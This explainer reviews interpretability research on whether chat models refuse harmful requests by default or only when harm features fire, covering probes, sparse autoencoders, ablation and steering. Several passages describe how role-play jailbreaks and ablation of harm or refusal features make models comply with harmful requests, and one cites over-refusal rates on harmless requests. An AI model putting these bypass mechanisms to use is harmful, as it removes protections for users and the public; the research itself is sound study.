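# Do language models refuse harmful requests by default, or only when they detect harm?

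## How chat models refuse and how researchers look inside them

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to people in conversation, and part of that training teaches it to refuse some requests. A typical chat model will describe two benefits of going to college if asked, but will apologise and decline if asked to develop a virus that destroys the data on a computer. Both requests appear in the collections that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compiled to study this difference for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

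There are two competing accounts of why a model answers one request and refuses the other. On the default account, refusal is active whenever a person addresses the assistant, and signs that the request is acceptable suppress it. The college question contains such signs, but the virus request doesn't. On the trigger account, refusal starts inactive, and signs of harm activate it. The model's replies would be the same under both accounts, so to tell them apart, researchers have to examine what happens inside the model between the end of the request and the first word of the reply.

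### From base model to chat model

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) in an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model adds "pickleball". It has no information about such a person, but sentences like this one usually end with the name of a sport, so a guess is a sensible continuation.

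The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies and is trained to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests, using example replies that decline them and ratings that reward declining. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) say that models learn to refuse during this stage. They add that outsiders know little about which refusals the training sets contain, because most of the sets are proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't settle the dispute between the two accounts by reading the training data.

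Post-training also sets a format, called the chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The model still predicts the next token, but it now continues from the start of the assistant's turn, so it writes the assistant's reply. When Lindsey and colleagues put the question about Michael Batkin to the same model in this format, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

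Researchers often measure a model's activity at the template tokens that follow the request. These tokens come after everything the user wrote and before anything the assistant writes, and they are identical across requests, so any difference in activity there must come from the preceding text. Arditi and colleagues call them post-instruction tokens and take their readings there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) calls the tokens that open the assistant's turn "Safety Tokens", on the view that the model's internal assessment of harm is concentrated in them.

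### Reading refusal off the first token

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Refusals open in only a few stock ways, so the probabilities at the start of a reply give a fair estimate of whether a refusal is coming. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) counted how replies to 330 harmful instructions began. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Google's Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

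Arditi and colleagues turn this regularity into a number. For each family of models they list the tokens that usually begin a refusal. For Gemma the list has one entry, "I"; for the Qwen models it has two, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". They add up the probabilities of the listed tokens to get P, and then take the log-odds:

refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

A value of zero means even odds. A P of 90% gives about +2.2, and a P of 10% gives about −2.2. The logarithm spreads out values of P very close to 0 or 1, where most clear-cut requests fall. The metric also takes little compute, since the model never has to write the reply. Lindsey and colleagues use the same regularity for a different purpose. Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned to begin refusals with "I apologize", so they treat the first "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse and trace its causes backwards.

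Qi and colleagues attribute this dependence on the first few tokens to how safety training works. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy replies that people wrote, and people do not naturally write replies that start helping with a crime and then stop. In RLHF, the model's own replies are scored. Once those replies reliably open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never occur, so training has hardly any chance to penalise them. A refusal opening also makes harmful text less likely to follow, even without safety training, because a base model has already learned that text beginning "I cannot fulfill" seldom goes on to comply.

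The measure can err in both directions. Many helpful replies also begin with "I". Arditi and colleagues print one reply to a request for proof that the Earth is flat that starts "I'm happy to help!" and then corrects the premise. Conversely, a refusal can start late. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusal wording, describes "explanatory prefaces", which discuss the particular request before the first phrase of refusal. A reply can also open with a refusal and then give the harmful material anyway. For reasons like these, Arditi and colleagues also score whole replies, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a separate model that judges whether the text is harmful.

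Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because they write out their working before they answer. Their first token begins that working, and *First Token Matters* (2026) treats this point as the onset of reasoning, so a probability measured there does not describe the reply. The measure is reasonable for the chat models that Arditi and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues studied, which answer straight away.

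### Two kinds of refusal

A reply that begins "I apologize, but I cannot" might end with "help you create malware" or with "find any record of that athlete". The first is a safety refusal, in which the model declines because of harm, and the second is a can't-answer refusal, in which it lacks the knowledge, ability or information to answer. A first-token measure gives the same result for both.

von Recum and colleagues draw the line between "should not" and "cannot". Under "should not" they place illegal requests, hazardous information, invasions of privacy, and sexual or violent content. Their "cannot" group takes in requests for output the model has no means of producing (a picture from a text-only model, for instance), skills it lacks, questions with a false premise, and missing information. The two groups overlap, as when somebody asks a text-only model for a graphic image. One category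 also fits the harm-based definition badly. A company that builds a product on a chat model can forbid a topic in its standing instructions, and the model may then decline a request that would hurt nobody.

Refusals with similar wording can have different causes. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a set of requests to isolate this difference. For example, if a request asks how to find a target's phone number, the model cannot answer if the target is fictional and should not answer if the target is real but sensitive. For each such pair, they wrote two close variants that a model should answer normally, one with an answerable target and one with a harmless target. The set has 213 of these groups of four. They note that earlier researchers had mostly studied the two kinds of refusal separately, with can't-answer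 refusals covered in work on hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and safety refusals in work on misuse.

The distinction matters because each account could be right about a different kind of refusal. The circuit that inspired the default account handles questions the model cannot answer, so separate evidence is needed on whether refusals of harmful requests work the same way.

### The parts of the network

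The chat models in this research are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Attention heads, several to a layer, carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer's effect as a sum:

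stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components added to it. The model converts the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how far a single attention head's output pushed it towards refusal.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that each represent one recognisable concept. They usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of possible vectors and measure how active it is by how far the current vector extends in that direction. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if its activity predicts the concept and causally affects the concept's expression.

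### Finding features

A linear probe is the simplest tool when researchers already have a concept in mind. They collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the model's activity on each as a vector. They then fit a weighted sum of the vector's numbers to separate the two groups.

A sparse autoencoder needs no concept in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few of them:

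activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Training pushes the sum to match the original activity and the strengths to stay sparse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, contrasts probes, which detect one chosen concept, with dictionary methods, which attempt a complete decomposition. After training, people or another model name each feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active and deciding what they have in common. A label such as "harmful request" is therefore an interpretation of a feature, and sometimes a rough one. Barez and colleagues warn that training the autoencoder again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features.

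While a sparse autoencoder describes activity at one place in the network, a transcoder describes a step of computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to later layers as well as its own. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to draw attribution graphs, each covering a single prompt. The nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, and each edge has a weight for how much one feature raised or lowered another feature or the output. The weight depends on how active the first feature is and how well the vector it writes lines up with the vector the second one reads. The edges that lower activity matter most in this dispute because the default account is a claim about inhibition.

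These graphs are incomplete. The transcoder only approximates the model, so each graph includes error nodes for the part it fails to reproduce. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head drew on one position and not another. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph also traces the features that were active and explains little about why others were inactive. This is the most awkward gap for studying refusal, because when a model answers a request it would normally refuse, the feature that matters is often an inactive one.

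### Present or used

If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, the model's activity contains information about harm, but the model may not refuse because of that information. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and that nothing in this procedure connects the probe's success to the model's output. He cites work in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned. A probe might also detect harm in a base model that hardly ever refuses anything.

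To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and watch the behaviour. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states the logic for a simpler property than refusal: if a model relies on an encoding, removing that encoding should damage its performance. Removal of this kind is ablation. For a direction r of length one, Arditi and colleagues ablate by measuring how far the activity vector x extends along r and subtracting exactly that much:

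x′ = x − (r · x) r

Removing r leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Steering instead adds a chosen vector v to the activity, x′ = x + v, and a larger v has a stronger effect. Researchers can also remove or steer single features by setting their strengths to zero, a high value or a negative value.

Ablation tests whether something is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient, but neither test is conclusive. A model may have several routes to the same behaviour, so it can still refuse after losing a component that normally contributes to refusal. Steering can push activity to levels that no ordinary request would produce, so a resulting refusal shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not that it usually does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls steering a fragile tool whose effects depend heavily on the layer, the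 strength, the prompts and the model. Barez and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the need for caution, since a direction that increases or decreases refusal may not be the only one in the model that does.

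## What each account predicts

Both accounts describe refusal as the result of signals that push it up or down, so one short formula can express either of them. Let h stand for the activity of features that represent harm, and g for the activity of features that represent an acceptable request (benign features, for short). To keep the arithmetic easy, each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The formula combines them into a score:

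s = b + (harm weight × h) − (benign weight × g)

The model refuses when s is above 0. The constant b is the score of a request that activates neither kind of feature. If we read s as log-odds, the scale of the metric that Arditi and colleagues use, a score of 3 means about a 95% chance of refusal and a score of −2 means about a 12% chance.

On the default account, b is above 0 and the benign features need a large weight to overcome it. On the trigger account, b is below 0 and the harm features need the large weight. The simplest version of each account leaves out the other kind of feature altogether:

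trigger account: s = −2 + 5h

default account: s = 3 − 5g

The numbers are invented. Only their signs and rough sizes matter.

### Why ordinary requests cannot decide the question

If a researcher tests a model only on familiar requests, each either clearly harmful (h = 1, g = 0) or clearly benign (h = 0, g = 1), the trigger and default formulas give identical scores. The trigger formula gives the harmful requests −2 + 5 = 3 and the benign ones −2. The default formula gives the harmful requests 3, because there is nothing to subtract, and the benign ones 3 − 5 = −2.

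Any default formula can be rewritten as a trigger formula when every request is either harmful or benign, because g then equals 1 − h. Here, substituting 1 − h for g in the default formula gives 3 − 5(1 − h) = −2 + 5h, which is the trigger formula. Formulas in between, with any b from −2 to 3, also produce the same two scores if the harm weight is 3 − b and the benign weight is b + 2. With b = 0.5, both weights are 2.5. Collecting more requests of the same two kinds doesn't show which formula is right, because every formula in the range fits all of them.

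Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data are consistent with more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of neural networks, using small networks trained on simple logic problems, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many different parts of a network computed the answer perfectly, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. Some of these incompatible explanations also passed strict causal tests. An intervention can therefore help decide between competing explanations only if they predict different results from it.

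Testing only on harmful requests is even weaker, since a model that refuses everything (s = 3 for every input) would also fit the results. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that a safety evaluation with only harmful inputs cannot distinguish a model that refuses correctly from one that refuses regardless of the request. Adding benign requests rules out the model that refuses everything but still leaves b undetermined.

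The two formulas give different scores only for requests with neither kind of feature, or with both:

| Request | h | g | Trigger: −2 + 5h | Default: 3 − 5g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 1 | 0 | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Benign only | 0 | 1 | −2, answers | −2, answers |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2, answers | 3, refuses |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3, refuses | −2, answers |

For the formulas in between, the score is b when neither feature is present and 1 − b when both are. Researchers could determine b by measuring either score cleanly.

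### Inhibition without a default

The mixed view, trigger with suppression, adds a signal p that holds refusal down:

s = −2 + 5h − 4p

Here p might come from an instruction to play a role or to reply in a certain format. A harmful request scores 3 without p and −1 with it, so the model refuses the first version and answers the second. If a researcher ablates p, the model refuses again, which would be good evidence that something in the model inhibits refusal. Such inhibition requires only a negative weight in the formula, so it doesn't show that the model refuses by default, which would require b to be above 0. In this example, an empty request, with h and p both 0, scores −2, and the model answers it.

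Role-play jailbreaks are a real candidate for p. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both inside a role-play prompt. They compared the model's average activity on the two sets. When role-play removed a refusal, the difference between harmful and benign remained strong over the words of the request but shrank at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Reversing selected internal changes associated with the role-play restored refusal. So these prompts inhibit refusal even though the model still represents the requests as harmful. This fits the trigger-with-suppression formula, but it reveals little about b because a harm signal was present throughout.

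Inhibition can also be part of an ordinary, successful refusal. Consider s = −2 + 7h − 2h, in which harm features activate one component that promotes refusal and another that partly opposes it. The total is the trigger formula again, yet a researcher would find a component inhibiting refusal on every harmful request. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found many such opposing components, which they call counterweights, in four chat models that were judging whether statements were true. They tested 81 directions, selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and 52 were counterweights to the neurons that carried most of the verdict. These counterweights don't show that the models call every statement false by default, and a component that lowers refusal doesn't by itself show that a model refuses by default.

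### Default in which context, and from which baseline

The constant b collects everything that stays the same across the inputs in a comparison. If all of them are chats, the effect of the chat format is part of b. Suppose the full formula is

s = −2 + 5c − 5g

where c is 1 in a chat and 0 in plain text. A researcher who studies only chats sees s = 3 − 5g and reports that refusal is on by default. One who also studies plain text sees a constant of −2 and reports that the chat format triggers refusal. They have described the same mechanism.

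The default account applies to chats. Lindsey and colleagues call the can't-answer features of Claude 3.5 Haiku active by default because features that fire broadly on exchanges between a person and the assistant activate them directly. The same model guessed "pickleball" when it was given the sentence about Michael Batkin without the chat format, so the claim wouldn't hold for text in general. It also doesn't necessarily hold for other models. Researchers had found that declining to answer is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in Google's Gemma 2, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse in a small Qwen model, where declining is not the default.

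The sign of b also depends on what counts as zero activity. If 95% of a model's requests are benign, the average of g is 0.95. A researcher might reasonably measure the benign feature as a departure from that average, g′ = g − 0.95, which turns the default formula, s = 3 − 5g, into s = −1.75 − 5g′. The constant is now negative, although nothing in the model has changed. For a sparse feature, zero means that the feature did not fire. The zero point of a direction in the residual stream is harder to justify, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (2024).

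This affects experiments because ablation must replace the value it removes with another one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual choices. Zero ablation writes a zero, mean ablation writes the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation writes the value from a different input. The paper notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. In the example above, zero ablation of g in a benign request gives a score of 3, so the model refuses. Mean ablation gives 3 − 5(0.95) = −1.75, so the model answers. Resample ablation can give either result, depending on whether the other request was harmful or benign.

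*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. If the average output normally suppresses a default refusal, mean ablation leaves that suppression in place and doesn't reveal the default. The choice of replacement had a large effect in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) when the experiment kept only the components that its method had identified as important for a prediction and replaced the rest. The model preserved 33% of its predictions with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. When the experiment instead removed the important components, the choice of replacement shifted the result by only seven points.

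### Tests that can separate the accounts

The formulas suggest four tests, two of which change the input and two of which change the model's activity:

- Give the model an input with neither harmful nor benign content. The default account predicts refusal, and the trigger account predicts an attempt to answer.
- Give the model an input with both. The trigger account predicts refusal, and the default account predicts an answer.
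- Ablate the harm features while the model processes a harmful request. The trigger account predicts that the refusal will disappear, and the default account predicts that it will stay.
- Ablate the benign features while the model processes a benign request. The default account predicts that a refusal will appear, and the trigger account predicts that the model will answer as before.

Both ablations turn a familiar request into one with neither feature, so their results should match those of the first test. If they don't, something other than h and g is affecting the result.

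Inputs with no content of either kind are hard to find. Text that the model cannot read comes closest, but the model may have learned to treat it as suspicious, or may reply only that it doesn't understand.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately in its test requests. The model refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming wording and 8% of those with plain wording. The study concludes that refusal responds mainly to harm, with a smaller effect from wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly found that refusals of harmless requests became less common as rewording made the requests less like the harmful ones in the model's safety training.

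Such over-refusal seems to count against the default account, since the benign content did not suppress refusal. But the alarming words may have weakened the benign features. The experimenter controlled the request's wording and true purpose, and neither of these is g in the formula. A convincing test would also measure the benign features and show that they were as active as usual.

There is more direct evidence on ablating harm features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) collected features that influence refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated features shared by all seven categories as refusal features and features specific to some categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features more than suppressing random features did, with a suppression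 rate of 0.48 against 0.05 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.51 against 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B. The probability that a response began with "I", which they used as a proxy for refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

The trigger account predicts this result, and the simple default formula, in which harm has no weight, does not. The formulas in between are harder to exclude. For example, a model with b = 1, a harm weight of 2 and a benign weight of 3 refuses by default, since a request with neither feature scores 1. A harmful request scores 3. Setting h to 0 lowers the score to 1, so the model still refuses, but setting h to −1 lowers it to −1, and the model complies. Yeo and colleagues usually test whether features control refusal by multiplying the features' activity by a negative number (−3 for Gemma and −1 for Llama), which goes beyond removing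 it. To rule out a default, an experiment would need to lower the harm features only to their level when harm is absent, and show that the model stops refusing.

Ablating benign features would test the default account most directly, but researchers would have to find those features first. Researchers studying can't-answer refusals have a specific target, because a question with a known answer activates features for knowing the answer. But acceptable requests range from recipes to tax advice and may have little in common except the absence of harm. If ablating a supposed benign feature produced no refusal, that could mean either that the default account is wrong or that the researcher chose the wrong feature.

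### Where a weighted sum breaks down

The score is a simplification because it gives each feature a fixed weight, whereas in real models a feature's effect can depend on which other features are active.

Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for using the two together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. A weighted sum over words could reproduce this case by giving each cleaner a moderate harm weight. But a model using that sum would also refuse any other pair of products with the same weights, including pairs that are safe to mix. The formula still works if h stands for the model's conclusion that the combination is dangerous rather than for the individual words, because the model then accounts for the interaction before computing the score.

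Other interactions affect the score itself. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes refusal circuits in which one attention head in the middle layers acts as a gate and later heads amplify its signal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate accounts for less than 1% of the direct push towards the output. But in all three models the researchers examined closely, disabling the gate suppressed most of the later contributions they tested. An additive formula can't represent such a gate because the gate multiplies the harm signal.

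Role-play may work in a similar way. In the formula s = −2 + 5h − 4p, the signal p lowers every score by 4, so harmful and benign requests in a role-play prompt score −1 and −6, still 5 apart. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the internal difference between harmful and benign requests shrank just before the reply. A multiplied term, s = −2 + 5h − 4hp, fits this finding better because the scores become −1 and −2, only 1 apart. The researchers also tried every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions, and found that a part with little effect on its own could have a large effect when combined with the others.

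Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found an interaction between features that could undermine the ablation tests. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of these features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter: 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. When the researchers ablated only the active features, the models complied on far fewer prompts, 372 of 861 for Llama and 103 for Gemma. They attribute this to dormant features that switch on and restore refusal when others are removed. If a model still refuses after its harm features are ablated, a backup trigger could therefore be the cause, and the refusal would not show that the model refuses by default.

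To look for such relationships, Prakash and colleagues fitted a formula with an additional term for each pair of features:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ vᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The x's are feature activities, and vᵢⱼ measures the joint effect of features i and j beyond their separate weights. The constant w₀ corresponds to b, but it cannot settle whether refusal is the default, because the formula was fitted to equal numbers of harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, and the accounts agree about both kinds of request.

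Researchers can check for an interaction between harm and benign content without knowing any of the weights. If the score is a plain sum, the scores for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as those for "harmful only" and "benign only" (1 in the worked example). If the measured log-odds clearly depart from this rule, the effect of harm depends on what else is in the request. Researchers could then no longer calculate the score for "both" from the other three, and would have to test "neither" and "both" separately.

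## The circuit that suggested the default account

The default account comes from research on invented facts, not harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find out what stops Claude 3.5 Haiku from guessing when it has no information. They examined why it apologised when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. In the circuit they describe, the model declines to answer unless it recognises what the question is about.

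### From the question to the apology

The attribution graph for the Batkin prompt contains two competing pathways. In one, sports features activate features that promote naming a sport. In the other, which is stronger on this prompt, can't-answer features promote an apology.

Two groups of features activate the can't-answer features. One group, the chat features, does so directly and fires on almost any exchange between a person and the assistant, so the chat format by itself pushes the model towards declining. The other group, the unknown-name features, responds to the words "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names. These features fire on last names quite generally, so the label "unknown name" is inferred from their connections.

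The researchers then asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". This time the can't-answer features were all weaker or inactive. Tracing their inputs showed that recognising the name suppresses the refusal by two routes. Features specific to Jordan inhibit the can't-answer features directly. They also activate a group of known-answer features, which fire when a question concerns something the model probably knows about and which inhibit the can't-answer features too.

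In simplified form, the circuit is:

can't-answer activity = chat input + unknown-name input − known-answer input

The chat input is part of the constant b, and the known-answer features take the place of g. If the chat input is enough to cause a refusal without an unfamiliar name, the circuit fits the default formula.

### Raising and lowering the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing one group of features at a time and recording the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The strengths below are multiples of baseline activity, and a minus sign means the researchers pushed the features below zero.

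| Prompt | Change | Most likely openings |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known-answer +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Can't-answer −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name −20× | Chess 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't-answer +20× | "I" 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Known-answer −20× | A token leading to words such as "Hypothetical", 91% |
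| Jordan | Unknown-name +20× | Basketball 99% |

The results fit the circuit well. On the Batkin prompt, all three changes replaced the apology with a sport, usually chess. Raising the can't-answer features on the Jordan prompt made an apology the most likely opening.

The other two Jordan results are harder to explain. Raising the unknown-name features twentyfold left the can't-answer features at about 8% of the level they reach on the Batkin prompt, and the model still answered "Basketball". Steering these features harder broke the model before it refused. The known-answer features were still fully active, so their inhibition of the can't-answer features may have outweighed the extra input, but Lindsey and colleagues list the result as unexpected.

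Lowering the known-answer features is the more important test because it comes closest to ablating a benign feature, which the default account predicts would cause a refusal. The model stopped answering "Basketball", but it didn't give its usual apology. It mostly wrote words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty. The prompt's request for a one-word answer may explain these odd replies, although the same instruction didn't prevent the apology about Batkin.

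The size of the changes also makes the results hard to interpret. When the researchers lowered the unknown-name features on the Batkin prompt, the can't-answer features fell to 7% of their usual level, although the chat format was the same and the known-answer features hardly changed. This suggests that the unfamiliar name had triggered the refusal and that the chat format contributed little, but a strength of −20× goes well beyond removal and could have cancelled the chat input too. Setting the unknown-name features to exactly zero would better test how much the chat format contributes alone. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed strengths far above the features' normal activity and conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation.

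### A familiar name without a known answer

The circuit could also explain some invented answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

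None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy. The researchers suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this recognition suppressed the refusal, even though the model did not know the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls such cases misfires of the known-answer circuit.

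Interventions supported this explanation. With the known-answer features at +5× on the Batson prompt, the model described Batson as a researcher but still declined to give a title. At +15× it invented a book called "The Batson Principle". On the Karpathy prompt, lowering the same features raised the can't-answer features, and lowering them far enough made the model apologise and ask for more context. The Karpathy result is better evidence for a default than the Jordan result because suppressing recognition produced an actual refusal, although it required pushing the features well below zero.

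### What the default covers

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from the direct connections between chat features and can't-answer features that "the model is skeptical of user requests by default". Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because the prompts in this part of their study all ask for a fact about a named person, and the can't-answer features represent missing information or a faulty premise. They did not check whether the same features are active when somebody asks for a poem or a translation, and they did not connect the features to harm.

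They are more precise in their later discussion of recurring patterns, where they list "default" circuits and describe this one as a default assumption that the model cannot answer a question. Their second example is the unknown-name features, since the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar until it recognises them. In its summary, Anthropic writes that "refusal to answer is the default behavior", but that passage, too, is about questions for which the model lacks information.

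This default cannot explain why a model refuses a harmful request that it knows how to fulfil. If knowing the answer suppresses the can't-answer features, a question about a dangerous procedure the model knows well should suppress them too, so the refusal must come from somewhere else. In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues trace the model's refusal to write an advertisement for bleach mixed with ammonia to a separate circuit that includes harmful-request features.

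### Earlier evidence from Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues built on *Do I Know This Entity?*, published four months earlier, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish known from unknown entities. They tested the models on thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

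For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they calculated a score:

unknown score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

The known score is the same subtraction in reverse. To find features that work for entities in general, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature with the highest result. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the chosen unknown-entity feature fired on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". It also fired on 53% of song titles released after the model's training data ended, while the known-entity feature fired on 6%.

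Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. But adding the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the unknown-entity feature also increased refusals, adding the known-entity feature did not reduce them at all.

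This looks more like a trigger than a default. If Gemma refused by default and recognition suppressed the refusal, adding the known-entity feature should have stopped many refusals, as raising the known-answer features did for Batkin. Gemma also doesn't always decline when it lacks the facts. Without steering, it said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no correct information about, was born in Berlin. With enough of the unknown-entity feature added, it said it could find no information about him. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the chosen known-entity feature may be only one of several that suppress refusal, and the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

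Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity feature reduces the attention that certain heads pay to the entity's name. These heads normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, so the feature makes those facts harder to retrieve as well as making refusal more likely. The Claude circuit may be missing a similar effect, because attribution graphs take attention as given and would not show it.

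The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. The researchers infer that post-training linked refusal to a recognition mechanism the base model already had. Different training could link them differently, so there is no strong reason to expect every chat model to have the same default.

### A model that seems to guess by default

Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B seems to have the opposite default. For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei assembled ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions. Many test sets contain only easy questions and questions about events after the model's training data ended, so the effects of a model's ignorance are hard to separate from those of an event's recency. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier periods, which the model could have learned to answer but probably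 hadn't.

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got 156 of the earlier questions wrong and refused none of them. For example, it said the 27th US president was Theodore Roosevelt, when it was William Howard Taft. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which name a year, and most of the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that the cutoff cue appears to trigger refusal and that ignorance alone does not.

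Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features for one that marks wrong answers. The best feature for refusals fired on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers, and adding its direction made the model begin with a refusal phrase on all 30 questions tested. Kazei found no similar feature for wrong answers. Kazei interprets this to mean that the model attempts an answer by default, and that a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt made without the necessary fact. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity, so it could have missed a relevant feature.

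The zeros in the table could also arise because obscure questions often mention familiar things. One question asks who won the 1968 Best Actor award for "In the Heat of the Night", and a model might recognise the film without knowing the actor. If Qwen had the Claude circuit, recognising the film could suppress a default refusal, as recognising Karpathy's name apparently did. To rule this out, researchers would have to find Qwen's known-entity features and set them to zero on these questions. If Qwen still guessed, that would count against the default account for Qwen.

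The original count also overstates the number of refusals. The Qwen model graded its own answers, and some of the replies it counted as refusals are false statements, such as the claim that there was no US Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025. A second grader with web search classed 38 of the 147 replies as wrong answers. The cutoff cue therefore triggers refusal less reliably than the original count suggests, but this doesn't make refusal look any more like a default.

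### Whether the default holds across models

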